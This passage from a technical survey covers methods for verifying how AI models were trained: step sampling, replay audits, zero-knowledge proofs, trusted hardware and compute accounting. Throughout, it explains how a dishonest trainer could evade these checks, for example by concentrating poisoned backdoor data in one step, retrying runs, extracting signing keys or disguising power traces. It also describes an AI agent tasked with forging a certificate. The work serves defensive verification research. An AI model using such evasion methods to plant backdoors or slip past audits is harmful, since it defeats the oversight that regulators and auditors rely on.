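Suppose the recorder checks each step with probability p, and a check always exposes an altered step. One altered step goes undetected with probability 1 − p. Because the recorder chooses independently at each step whether to check it, k altered steps all go undetected with probability (1 − p)^k.

| Altered steps | All escape if 1% of steps are checked | All escape if 10% are checked |
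|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.003% |
| 460 | 1% | practically never |

The length of the run does not appear in the formula. In a run of 80,957 steps, like Open-1B's, a trainer who altered only 460 steps (0.6%) would almost certainly be caught. Sampling is therefore a strong defence against anyone who cheats throughout a run, for example by training on a large undeclared dataset or regularly skipping work.

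Random checks offer little protection against a trainer who cheats only once. If 1% of steps are checked and a trainer spreads 500 poisoned documents, which together plant a backdoor, across 500 steps, the chance of escaping detection is below 1%. The chance rises to 90% if the trainer puts 50 documents in each of ten steps, and to 99% if all 500 go into a single step. A single step can hold them all, since one of Open-1B's main steps contained about 4.7 million tokens.

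Liu and Sharma spread their test alterations evenly over the run, which is the easier case for the recorder, so their near-certain detection does not apply to a trainer who concentrates the poison. It is unclear how well a backdoor from one early step would survive the rest of training, but the trainer could choose one of the last steps. The poisoning research that Liu and Sharma cite found that an attacker needs a nearly constant number of samples, so a larger model, with its larger batches, would give the attacker more room to hide them.

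A check can also miss some alterations. Hidden data usually changes the optimiser's running averages, which the recorder compares in full, so the formula holds for that case. Editing the weights directly does not change those averages, so only the fingerprint and the one random weight can reveal the edit. In a model with two billion weights, an edit to 100 of them has a one in 20 million chance of including the random weight. Liu and Sharma's proven worst-case guarantee is therefore much weaker than (1 − p)^k.

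Such an edit would also have to be useful to the trainer. Liu and Sharma tried to find one in a model with 100 million weights by changing its answers to chosen texts while keeping the fingerprint the same. Every attempt they plotted was detectable from the fingerprint, and the closer they kept the fingerprint to the original, the less they could change those answers without damaging the model elsewhere.

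A dishonest trainer might also keep retrying until its altered steps escape the checks, since the recorder shows at once which steps it has checked. Liu and Sharma therefore register each attempt in advance and treat an abandoned run as rejected. Their formula suggests that a run with 100 altered steps escapes detection 37% of the time, so a cheat would need fewer than three attempts on average, far below the 100 or so full runs they argue it would take. The rule about abandoned runs is therefore essential, but it is awkward for honest trainers because their machines sometimes fail. Gensyn, for example, had to restart Open-1B several times from earlier checkpoints.

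### The recorder on the trainer's machine

An auditor who reads a Witnesses certificate checks only the recorder's signatures, the links between its records and the results it reported. The auditor does not repeat any training, which the recorder already did on the trainer's machines. A trainer who extracted the recorder's keys could write a valid certificate for a run that never took place. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) notes that in reinforcement learning, an unaltered record may not come from the claimed training procedure.

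Liu and Sharma protect the keys with white-box cryptography, which scrambles a program and its keys so that even the computer's owner cannot easily separate them. They call the program's resistance to tampering an "engineering assumption". The recorder also runs in the same Python interpreter as the trainer's code, which might replace functions the recorder relies on. To prevent this, the recorder hashes those functions and checks the hashes on every call. Liu and Sharma describe this protection as best effort.

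To test the recorder, Liu and Sharma gave it to an AI agent running Kimi K3 and asked the agent to produce a valid certificate that concealed undeclared data. After eight hours it had not produced one. This is weak evidence that the recorder is secure, because a trainer with a valuable model could spend months on the problem and hire specialists. Liu and Sharma have not commissioned a professional security audit. Their mathematical proofs assume a stronger design, in which a cryptographic proof confirms that the recorder ran correctly, but they built a faster, weaker version.

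For a leaderboard of academic models this may be good enough, because few researchers would break obfuscated software to move up a few places. Regulators and rival states face more determined trainers and could not rely on it.

### Drawing the sample after the run

An auditor can avoid trusting a program on the trainer's machine by waiting until the trainer has committed to the whole record, then choosing which steps to repeat on its own hardware. Like any replay, this requires stored checkpoints and access to the data.

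*ReplayAudit* uses this method for fine-tuning, where runs are short and small samples miss a lot. If an auditor checks ten of 200 steps at random, the chance of catching at least one bad step is 5% if there is one, 23% if there are five, and 41% if there are ten. To improve these odds, the auditor ranks the steps by how sharply the reported loss changed and how far the weights moved, then draws part of the sample from the most unusual steps and the rest at random from the others.

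Using the provider's reports to guide the sample cut the median audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates. But when the provider had skipped updates, the altered steps looked ordinary, and the audit took 38% longer than one with a purely random sample. The researchers set the sample sizes using their knowledge of which steps they had altered, which a real auditor would not have. The provider also writes the reports, so it could smooth them to hide altered steps.

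An auditor with a different kind of chip must still decide how much numerical difference to tolerate. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, try to solve this problem by comparing gradients instead of weights, because an optimiser may clip or scale a gradient before applying it, making a deliberate change too small to notice in the weights. A single overall distance can also hide a large change to a few numbers. OVIG therefore sorts the differences between two gradients by size and sets a separate limit at many points along the sorted list.

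To set limits on how much honest runs may differ, Su and colleagues first repeated short stretches of honest training on nine NVIDIA GPUs and one AMD GPU, then tripled the largest differences they saw. The provider then trains, saves its state at regular intervals, and publishes Merkle roots of the saved states on a blockchain. After the roots are published, a random draw chooses which intervals to check. Each member of a committee repeats those intervals and compares the gradients at its own final weights with the gradients at the provider's, and the committee decides by majority.

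Su and colleagues tested OVIG against shortcuts such as dropping part of each batch, reusing old gradients and computing in lower precision. They also tested an attacker who knows OVIG's limits and adds as much of a harmful gradient as those limits allow. OVIG rejected every shortcut, and none of the harmful gradients that stayed within its limits changed the model's chosen answers. Without a check, the same attack changed 86 of Qwen3-4B's 100 chosen answers. Comparing weights by distance worked for that model when the verifier checked every step, but failed every time with intervals of 2,000 steps. The researchers built simplified versions of the rival checks, so the comparison is approximate. Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the attack, since the accuracy of an attacked image classifier fell by only 0.08 points.

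In a projected run of a million steps, with 5% of the intervals checked by five committee members, OVIG added 14.3% to the computing. Saving the state every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduced the storage from about 91 tebibytes to 46 gibibytes. But OVIG's perfect score applies only to intervals the committee opens. The committee would open 25 of the run's 500 intervals, so a provider who cheats in only one interval has a 95% chance of escaping detection.

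Su and colleagues cover the gap by having the provider pay a deposit, some or all of which is lost if the committee rejects an interval. If an audit has a 5% chance of catching the provider and a 0.5% chance of wrongly rejecting honest work, their formula requires about $21 of extra deposit for every dollar that the cheating is worth. This is manageable if the provider would only save a little on electricity, but not if it would gain millions from a hidden backdoor. OVIG also depends on an honest majority in the committee, and its limits may need recalibrating when the model or training method changes.

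### Showing that test data stayed out of training

A benchmark score means little if the model trained on the questions. A certificate can address this by listing the data used in every training step and making undeclared data risky to use. The benchmark's publisher could hash its questions and search the certificate for the hashes, without asking the trainer for the dataset.

The search finds only matching wording, so a trainer could paraphrase the test questions and declare the result as ordinary data. The certificate also covers only training from the initial weights onward, so if the trainer began with an existing model, the questions may already have influenced it. Liu and Sharma assume that a trainer cannot hide much in the initial state, because the auditor can inspect it. That is plausible for random numbers from a published seed, but nobody can read test questions out of a pretrained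 model's weights. A run that starts from a pretrained model would also need a certificate for that model, as Jia and colleagues required.

Most models have no certificate, so outsiders try to infer from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a text. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) tests such methods on OLMo 2, whose training data is public. Two methods based on how well the model predicts a text averaged 0.65 and 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On text from pretraining, they scored only 0.56 and 0.59.

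Detectors aimed at whole benchmarks have similar trouble. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) attributes their failures to scale and to differences between the texts being compared. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) cites an evaluation on 25 models in which only 201 of 335 audit results were correct.

Shihab and colleagues explain why a finding of "no evidence" can be uninformative. An audit's power to detect a leak depends on the number of questions and on how differently the model treats those it has seen. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and a detector's average scores for seen and unseen questions differ by 0.3 standard deviations. By their formula, the audit will reliably detect a leak only if the model saw at least about 26% of the questions. They found the formula unreliable for small samples, so they recommend simulating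 the test first in those cases. When they added benchmark questions to a small model's training data, exact copies left a clearer trace than paraphrases, so paraphrasing also weakens these tests.

*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) notes that almost every way of detecting leaked questions requires either the training corpus or an assumption about what models memorise. Using only questions written after the model's cutoff date helps, but the trainer supplies that date, and later fine-tuning can blur it. A model with internet access may also find the answers during the test, which training records would not show. To detect that, an auditor has to examine the test's transcripts, tool calls and network logs.

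## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof of training would avoid two weaknesses of random checks, which usually miss cheating in a single step and require the auditor to either see the trainer's data or trust a program on the trainer's machines. Marlow could give Dana a short file proving that Heron came from a committed dataset by a stated procedure, and Dana could check it within seconds without seeing the data or the weights. Researchers have produced such proofs for small networks and for small adjustments to larger ones, but not for the full training of a large language model.

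### What the proof states

*ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou et al., 2026) defines a zero-knowledge proof of training for models built from decision trees, and the definition also works for neural networks. The trainer publishes a training program, Train, along with a commitment to the dataset D and another to the model M. The trainer then proves that it knows a D and an M that match the commitments, and that M = Train(D), meaning that running the program on D produces exactly M.

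That equation rules out a hidden dataset, because extra data would have produced different weights. The program also has to fix the starting weights, or the trainer could begin with weights already trained on other data. The equation does not reveal what D contains, so a trainer could use pirated books and still prove that the training was done correctly. To exclude such books, Melissaris and colleagues suggest a further proof about D itself, for example that it contains no works from a list of protected works.

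A proof system for training needs three properties:

- Completeness: a trainer who followed the procedure can always produce a proof that the auditor accepts.
- Soundness: a trainer who did not follow it has only a negligible chance of producing such a proof. The stricter version that Melissaris and colleagues use also requires the trainer to know the dataset and the model, and not merely to claim that they exist.
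- Zero knowledge: the auditor learns nothing about the data or the weights beyond the truth of the statement.

Most systems also aim for short proofs that are quick to check. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) warns that people in the cryptocurrency business often call a proof "zero-knowledge" when it is only short and may hide nothing.

### Why training is hard to prove

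A proof system rewrites a computation as equations between whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, as hours wrap around at 12. This arithmetic is exact, so numbers can be added in any order, which can greatly reduce the computation needed.

Suppose a trainer claims that matrix C is the product of A and B, where A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). To check this without repeating the multiplication, the auditor picks a random vector, say (1, 2). Multiplying B by this vector gives (17, 23), and multiplying A by that result gives (63, 143). Multiplying C by the original vector also gives (63, 143), so the claim passes. If the trainer had written 51 instead of 50, the last number would have been 145. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, this test takes 300 million multiplications, compared with a trillion for the full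 product.

Rounding can make the auditor reject an honest trainer. Suppose that on the three-digit computer A is the single number 1.07, B is the pair (1.08, 1.08) and the random vector is (1, 1). Each entry of C is 1.1556, which rounds to 1.16, so C times the vector is 2.32. B times the vector is 2.16, and 1.07 times that is 2.3112, which rounds to 2.31. The test fails because the two results differ.

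Existing systems convert the model to fixed-point numbers, which are whole numbers with an agreed position for the decimal point, so the proof covers a different calculation from the one an ordinary GPU run performs. A trainer can avoid this mismatch by using fixed-point arithmetic from the start of training, though this usually lowers the model's quality somewhat. Melissaris and colleagues found that fixed-point versions of their tree models stayed within 1% of the usual accuracy.

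They also warn that the wrap-around makes cheating possible. If numbers wrap at 97, then 60 + 40 equals 3. A dishonest trainer could choose intermediate values that wrap, so that a wrong model satisfies the equations. The proof must therefore also show that every intermediate value stays within its proper range. Melissaris and colleagues say this danger applies to proofs about machine learning in general.

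Training also produces a huge number of intermediate values, and the proof has to account for all of them. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one fine-tuning step of a model with seven billion weights uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU only because the program handles one layer at a time. Each step includes a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimiser update, and a large run has many steps. Xia and colleagues also found that the most demanding part of the work changes with the proof system and the length of the text, so faster hardware for one part is of limited help.

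### The systems built so far

*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) was one of the earliest systems for neural networks. ReLU, a common operation in these networks, replaces negative numbers with zero, which additions and multiplications cannot express directly. zkDL has the trainer commit separately to the sign and size of each number, which turns ReLU into ordinary arithmetic. These commitments also fix the values between layers, so the trainer can prove similar operations from different layers and steps together. Proving took less than a second per step for an image classifier with 10 million weights. A summary posted by IACR (2023), an association of cryptographers, gave a time of under a minute for a network with 200 million weights.

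*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes Kaizen, a method in which the proof of each training step also confirms the proof before it, so the last proof covers the whole run. However long the training lasted, that last proof is 1.63 megabytes and an auditor can check it in 130 milliseconds. But proving one step for an image classifier with 10 million weights took 15 minutes. At that rate, a run of 10,000 steps would take 104 days to prove.

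*VeriLoRA* (2025) extended proofs of training to language models by limiting which weights change. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. VeriLoRA proves the forward pass, the backward pass and the update for one batch. For a model with 13 billion weights, this takes about 250 seconds on one GPU, which Xia and colleagues put at roughly a thousand times as long as the training step. At that rate, proving a short fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would take almost three days.

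*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) also trains only adapters, but its proof covers rules about the data. The trainer commits to the sources, their licences and a quota for each source, then proves that every batch came from the declared sampling method and stayed within the quotas. Folding the steps together gives one certificate of 4 to 6 megabytes. The fixed-point approximations raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 2% to 3%. The proof starts from a public base model, so it does not cover that model's training.

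In *ZKPROV*, Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025) save computation by leaving out the training steps and proving only that a model is tied to a dataset signed by an authority, such as a hospital. They describe the result as a statistical guarantee that the model could not have reached its state without the dataset. Even if that holds, a proof that omits the training steps cannot rule out that the model also learned from other data.

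Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider it impractical to prove every backward pass of a large language model with current techniques. In their system, the trainer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the trainer proves the model's loss on that text. The computation needed for the proof does not depend on the length of the training run. However, the proof does not link the weights to any training data, and someone who stole the model could produce the same proof.

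These published times come from different models and machines, so they allow only a rough comparison.

| System | What the proof covers | Largest model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | training steps | 10 million weights (200 million in the 2023 summary) | under 1 second per step (under a minute) |
| Kaizen | all steps, linked | 10 million weights | 15 minutes per step |
| VeriLoRA | fine-tuning steps, adapter only | 13 billion weights, nearly all fixed | about 250 seconds per step |
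| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | fine-tuning steps and data quotas, adapter only | not reported | 17 to 31 seconds per step |
| ZKPROV | link to an authorised dataset | language models | under 1 second |
| zkLLMPoT | loss of a finished model | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds per audit, main operations only |

### A design for the largest runs

The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights, and training changes all of them at every step. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes a way to audit the pretraining of such models. The proofs would cover only random samples of the run, but in the same rounded arithmetic that the GPUs used. Nobody has built the system, and its costs are estimates for a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights and a training budget of $100 million.

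**Commitments before training.** The trainer writes a specification of one training step. It lists every operation in every layer, the number formats, the order of additions, the division of work among the GPUs and the random seeds. The trainer then publishes one hash:

h = H(H(specification) ‖ Merkle root of the data ‖ Merkle root of the starting weights)

The specification stays secret, so the auditor learns little more than the model's number of layers and rough scale. The auditor commits to a secret random number that will later determine what to check, so neither side can adapt its choices to the other's.

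At every training step, the GPUs hash six sets of numbers in each of the 126 layers: the layer's input and output, the result of attention, and the three sets of numbers from which attention computes that result. These total about 35 gigabytes per step. The hashes form a chain, and when training ends, the auditor signs the last link and reveals the secret number.

The trainer also has to be able to recreate any step that the auditor picks. A snapshot of 405 billion weights at two bytes each takes 810 gigabytes, so the latest 100 snapshots take 81 terabytes, and all the snapshots from a run of 100,000 steps would take 81,000 terabytes. The trainer can store occasional checkpoints and recompute the steps between them, or the auditor can sample each stretch of the run before the trainer deletes it. A trainer that cannot produce a sampled step fails the audit, because otherwise it could hide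 cheating by claiming to have lost the steps that would expose it.

All these hashes come from the trainer, who could make up consistent numbers for a run that never took place. The auditor therefore installs a passive network tap on the cables between the machines, which copies and hashes the traffic. Because the run is deterministic, the specification and the committed numbers determine which bytes should cross each cable. For each sampled number that travelled between machines, the trainer must prove that its own hash and the tap's hash cover the same value.

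A weaker version needs no new device. It uses programmable network cards in the trainer's machines that sign what they observe. For both versions, the security analysis assumes that nobody has tampered with the tap and that it is not colluding with the trainer. The tap also cannot observe traffic between GPUs inside the same machine.

Before the main run, the trainer produces an opening proof. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset, and the trainer performs one complete step on them from the committed starting weights. The trainer then proves that the examples belong to the dataset and that the step followed the specification. It cannot prepare the result in advance because it cannot predict the examples. The opening proof shows that the trainer can run code that follows the specification, but it shows nothing about later steps.

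**Random challenges.** Suppose the auditor picks at random one number in the output of a matrix multiplication. The trainer loads the stored weights and repeats the step on its GPUs. It then gives the output number, and the row of inputs and column of weights that produce it, to a public checking program that runs inside a proof system. The program uses Merkle paths to confirm that all three match the trainer's earlier hashes. It multiplies and adds in the declared order, rounds exactly as the GPU would, and compares the result with the output number. The auditor receives a proof that every check passed, without seeing the numbers.

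Since the shortcut for matrix products does not work with rounding, the program has to redo every multiplication behind each sampled number. In one of Llama's matrices, each output number takes 16,384 multiplications, and each multiplication with its addition requires about 90 equations. Peigné and colleagues assume that 1,024 GPUs can prove a billion equations per second. Proving a sample of 4,605 output numbers would then take about seven seconds, and proving all 33.6 million would take almost 14 hours.

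### What the samples would catch

If 1% of the numbers in a matrix are wrong, 4,605 random samples miss all of them with probability 0.99^4605, or about 10^-20. That probability rises to 1% if 0.1% of the numbers are wrong, and to about 95% if one in 100,000 is wrong.

These figures apply to a matrix that the auditor has chosen to check, and the auditor must also choose the right step. If the trainer altered 1% of all steps and the auditor samples 1,000 steps, the chance of missing every altered step is about 4 in 100,000. A single altered step would usually go undetected, as in the sampling schemes of the previous section, so Peigné and colleagues describe their guarantee as "detection-grade".

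### Enforcing a limit on computation

Sampling works better for checking how much computation a run used. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk above a threshold of about 10^25 operations, and regulators currently rely on what trainers report. In Peigné and colleagues' design, the trainer includes a maximum number of operations in the hash it publishes before training. Each step proof adds that step's operations to a running total and shows that the total is still within the maximum. If every step takes 10^20 operations and the maximum is 10^25, the total reaches the maximum after 100,000 steps, and the trainer cannot produce a valid proof for the next one.

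A trainer could try to understate the work in several ways, and most of them leave obvious traces:

- If the model is wider than declared, its weights do not fit the shape of the committed Merkle tree.
- If it has more layers than declared, the chain of layer hashes ends in the wrong place, and the tap records too much traffic.
- If the run has more steps than declared, the tap counts more rounds of communication than the trainer's chain contains.
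- If the trainer uses twice the declared data, half the steps contain undeclared batches. Seven random checks would miss all of them less than 1% of the time. For 10% extra data, the auditor needs 49 checks.

Peigné and colleagues estimate that checking only the computation limit would cost $15,000 to $25,000. The same approach could enforce a promise not to use reinforcement learning, or a limit on the share of the data that a public classifier flags as dangerous.

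The limit covers only the declared run, so the trainer could still use other machines that have no tap. The trainer could also train a model elsewhere, commit to the resulting weights as its "starting weights" and count operations only from there. Peigné and colleagues leave a proof of the starting weights' origin to later work.

### Two very different estimates of the cost

Peigné and colleagues expect their design to add 2% to 10% to the cost of training. Most of that comes from making the run deterministic, which added 1.6% to 8.2% in their tests on a model with seven billion weights and eight GPUs. They estimate that hashing would add another 0.5% to 1.5%. A typical set of challenges would cost about $326,000, or a third of a per cent of the budget, and would include only ten complete steps. These figures leave out the cost of splitting single matrices across the GPUs in a machine. This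 practice is common, and the deterministic settings they tested cut its communication speed by at least 64%.

By contrast, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimated that zero-knowledge proofs would add an overhead of about 500,000 times, according to Peigné and colleagues. The two estimates are compatible because the larger one is for proving the full computation and the smaller one is for checking samples. Peigné and colleagues' own assumptions also imply a very large overhead for full proofs. Checking every number in every matrix product would take about 5.5 × 10^18 equations per step. At their price of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to roughly $3 billion for a training step that costs about $1,000, an overhead of some three million times. Sampling the numbers within a step reduces the cost of proving a complete step to about $14,000. Proving all 100,000 steps would still cost $1.4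 billion, or 14 times the training budget, so the auditor has to sample the steps as well.

The low estimate could also be wrong. Peigné and colleagues say the assumed proving speed may be optimistic, and the number of equations per multiplication could be anywhere from 50 to 150. Both uncertainties affect the price of the challenges more than the total, which depends mainly on determinism.

### The 36-month forecast

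In June 2026, Peigné and colleagues estimated that a deployable proof of concept was about 36 months away, which would mean mid-2029. They expect special-purpose verification chips to take six to ten years. Their forecast depends on thirteen open problems, which fall into four groups:

- Proofs: a shortcut for checking rounded matrix products, fewer equations per multiplication, and a proof of backpropagation (the backward pass).
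- Arithmetic: deterministic attention with less than 5% overhead, and checks that adapt to the rounding of different chips.
- Hardware: an openly designed tap that keeps up with the fastest links, a fixed rule for finding a model's numbers in the bytes on a cable, a witness for traffic inside a machine, and a way to tell hardware faults from cheating.
- Coverage: mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, and a tool that turns ordinary training code into a specification.

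Faults are a problem because a run of this size probably has between a hundred and a thousand silent hardware errors, and someone cheating could disguise changes as faults.

Peigné and colleagues consider the proof of backpropagation the riskiest item. They want a proof for a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, that uses the GPU's own floating-point numbers and matches its gradients bit for bit. Their statement that nobody has demonstrated a proof of backpropagation for a million parameters or more is accurate only for this kind of proof. zkDL and Kaizen both proved backward passes for networks with 10 million weights, VeriLoRA did so for adapters on far larger models, and a 2025 abstract published by IACR announces "fully provable back-propagation". These earlier systems used fixed-point or other whole-number versions of the calculation. If the floating-point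 proof turns out to be impossible, the design will have to change.

Even if the forecast holds, the first version would cover only the pretraining of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek's, select which weights to use while they run, so the specification cannot list the exact calculation in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model's own answers become its training data, and the trainer cannot commit to them beforehand. Peigné and colleagues regard both as extensions to the same design. They chose dense pretraining because it is the simplest case and every later stage builds on it. But they acknowledge that the most capable models depend increasingly on both techniques, so a trainer could pass every check on pretraining and still do much of the important work outside the proof.

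## Trusted hardware and measurement from outside

Proofs that cover every step of training are still far too slow for large models. A trusted execution environment, which is a protected area of a chip, is much faster. Marlow could run its ordinary training program there, and the chip would sign a statement of what it had run.

### Remote attestation

Engineers call this procedure remote attestation. For Heron, it would work as follows:

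1. At the factory, the chip maker fuses a secret key into the chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. Before the run, the auditor sends Marlow a fresh random number, the challenge.
3. Marlow loads the training program into the protected environment, and the chip hashes what it loads. This hash is the measurement.
4. The program trains Heron, hashing the data as it reads them and the weights when it finishes.
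5. The chip signs the measurement, the challenge and the program's hashes together.
6. The auditor checks the signature against the maker's certificate and checks the challenge, so that Marlow cannot reuse an old statement. The auditor then compares the measurement with the expected value.

NVIDIA's H100 already has most of the parts needed for trusted hardware. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), it has keys fused in during manufacture and checks the signature on its firmware when it starts. It can also attest its state to a protected environment on the machine's main processor.

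Marlow holds the key that signs its ordinary training records, but software on Marlow's machines is not supposed to be able to read the chip's key. Someone still has to supply the expected value in step 6. If Marlow adds a line that reads a hidden file, the measurement changes, but the auditor can interpret the change only if someone trustworthy has read the approved program. Otherwise, a match shows only that Marlow ran the program it named.

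### Signed statements about data, training and tests

*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) uses this procedure to produce signed entries for model cards, the short documents that describe a model to its users. It runs separate protected programs to calculate statistics about a dataset, train a model, test it and answer a query. The training program's statement contains the hashes of the dataset, the model's design, the settings and the finished weights. The testing program's statement contains the score and the hashes of the weights and the test data. An auditor can match the two statements by the hash of the weights and conclude that a model trained on this dataset got this score. A trainer can also attest to the ratio of men to women in a dataset without showing anyone the records.

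Laminator runs on ordinary processors, where training a text classifier with two million weights took 59 hours. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to language models by combining an Intel processor that protects a whole virtual machine with an H100 GPU. The GPU proves its configuration to the virtual machine, and the two exchange data over an encrypted channel.

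Large datasets do not fit in protected memory, so they stay on a disk the trainer controls. Marlow could present honest data for hashing, then swap in other data before training. PAL\*M prevents this by hashing each record as the program reads it. Training reads records in random order, which would change an ordinary chain of hashes, so PAL\*M converts each record's hash to a number, multiplies the numbers together and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large prime. If three records' hashes convert to 3, 5 and 7, the product is 105 in any order. Each hash also includes the record's position, so Marlow can't substitute record 9 for record 4.

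The table shows how much longer each job took than the same job without measurement and signing. The PAL\*M figures are for datasets on disk.

| Signed statement about | Laminator (processor only) | PAL\*M (one GPU) |
|---|---|---|
| a training run | up to 0.32% | 5.9% |
| a fine-tuning run | not tested | up to about 2% |
| a test score | up to 0.35% | 0.2–12.6% |
| statistics about a dataset | 0.4–2.1% | 74% |
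| a single answer | 40–3,955% | 84–198% |

Some of these figures are higher than the published ones because Chantasantitam and colleagues divide the extra time by the length of the run with measurement included. Their 42.5% for dataset statistics means the job took 74% longer. Hashing a record takes about 2.4 milliseconds whatever the job, which adds little to the 300 or so that fine-tuning spends on it but a lot to the 4 needed to count its words. A trainer has to compute the statistics only once per dataset.

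Signing each answer separately can take much longer than producing it, because a small model may answer in under a millisecond while the chip takes about 30 milliseconds to sign. Duddu and colleagues suggest having the chip attest to a signing key once and using that key for every answer. They report that this lowers the overhead to between 0.17% and 1.17%, but the overhead is 17% to 117% based on their timings. In the smallest case, the method adds 0.88 milliseconds to a job that takes 0.75 milliseconds. Most of the added time is spent hashing the model again for every answer.

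Both teams used a protected machine as their baseline, so the table leaves out the overhead of the protected environment itself. The largest model that Chantasantitam and colleagues trained from scratch was GPT-2, with 124 million weights. For larger models, with up to eight billion weights, they trained only adapters.

### Several organisations training one model

In federated learning, several data holders, such as hospitals, train one model without pooling their records. Each trains a copy on its own data and sends the changes to a coordinator, which averages them and returns the new model for another round. Every participant has to trust all the others, because a hospital might skip the step that removes personal information, and the coordinator might leave out one hospital's changes.

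Guo, Paverd and colleagues (2024), who present the *ExclaveFL* system (called VerifiableFL in an earlier version), argue that ordinary attestation suits this setting poorly. A measurement taken at the start shows which program a hospital loaded, but not what happened in the following rounds. Attestation also relies on secrets in protected memory, which researchers have repeatedly found ways to leak. A hospital that extracted the key to its own attested connection could send any changes it liked.

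ExclaveFL uses "exclaves", which protect code from interference but let the operator read everything inside. The only secret is the signing key, which a separate security processor holds. After every operation, the exclave signs a record containing hashes of the code, inputs and outputs. The auditor links records when the output hash of one matches the input hash of another. If someone alters a hospital's model update on the way to the coordinator, the hashes differ, so the link is missing. If a hospital skips the step that adds noise to protect patients' privacy, its training record links directly to the averaging step.

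The auditor sees hashes but not the patients' data. Checking a set of simulated records for 100 participants and 1,000 rounds took 19 seconds on a small machine. In tests with four participants, the system reduced training speed by less than 12%.

Real exclaves would require AMD to change its firmware. Guo and colleagues imitated them with software that holds the signing key on the main processor, which they acknowledge is somewhat less secure. ExclaveFL can show that the agreed program processed a hospital's data, but not whether the data were poisoned before training began.

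### What the signature depends on

An auditor who accepts an attestation trusts the chip maker to have designed the chip properly and kept its keys safe. Anyone who obtained those keys could sign statements about runs that never happened. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, cites an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's protected environments and related security hardware. Makers can fix some of these with new firmware, but a flaw in the chip itself usually remains until the chip is replaced. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

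Physical access is a further problem. In 2025, researchers disclosed two practical attacks that extract secrets from protected machines, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that a proper fix requires new hardware. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) notes that NVIDIA's protection for GPUs does not aim to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. *TEE Anchor* notes that these attacks fail if the attacker can't reach the machine, so a guarded data centre is safer. This helps a cloud customer who fears outsiders, but not an auditor who suspects Marlow, if Marlow owns the building and employs the guards.

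Size is the third limit. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI's account of a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers that May, describes current protected environments as generally impractical for large-scale training or use of models whose weights take up several terabytes. The GPU in the PAL\*M tests had 94 gigabytes of memory. A model with two terabytes of weights would need 22 such GPUs just to store them, and training needs much more memory. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave training across many machines to future work, including how to handle a corrupt machine.

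### The run that nobody declared

Even if these limits disappeared and Marlow could prove everything about how it trained Heron, it could still have trained a second model on the same machines at night, or in another building. Replay, certificates, proofs and attestation all start from a run the trainer has declared, so they would not reveal one it kept hidden.

Baker and colleagues therefore divide verification into two tasks. The first is to check that declared uses of AI chips match the operator's description and follow the rules. The second is to check that there are no undeclared uses, in known or hidden data centres. For a known data centre, they propose comparing the total declared work with what the chips could have done.

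For example, a chip that can perform 10^15 operations per second, roughly an H100, performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour if it achieves 40% of that speed in practice. A declared run of 10^25 operations then accounts for about 6.9 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 10,000 chips. If those chips were busy for 60 days, the operator has another 31 days to explain. But if the operator says that the chips achieved only 20%, the same run accounts for 58 days, and the operator could hide a second run of equal size.

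Real utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task and software. Baker and colleagues would have the verifier assume that the operator ran the declared work efficiently, so that unexplained time stands out. A dishonest operator could add useless calculations to the declared program, or claim to have run the same job more often than it did. The verifier would have to inspect the code and look for duplicate jobs.

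Outsiders who estimate how much computing went into a model face the same uncertainty and have no access to the data centre. They can multiply the number of chips, the length of the run and the likely utilisation, but if each guess is 50% too high, the result is about 3.4 times the true figure. Such an error could wrongly put a model above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations. Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that public estimates of its training compute had typically been too high, but this is a developer's own report, as are the figures that regulators use for the threshold.

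### Power, memory and missing chips

Sensors outside the chips can show how the machines spent their time. A GPU's own power readings are less useful because an operator can fake or replay them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current flowing to a GPU with an external probe. They recorded 930 five-second traces covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of computing. A classifier trained on these traces distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The optimiser's update at the end of each step made training particularly easy to recognise. An operator could change the program to disguise this pattern, and Gargiulo and Kulp recorded another 680 traces using four such disguises.

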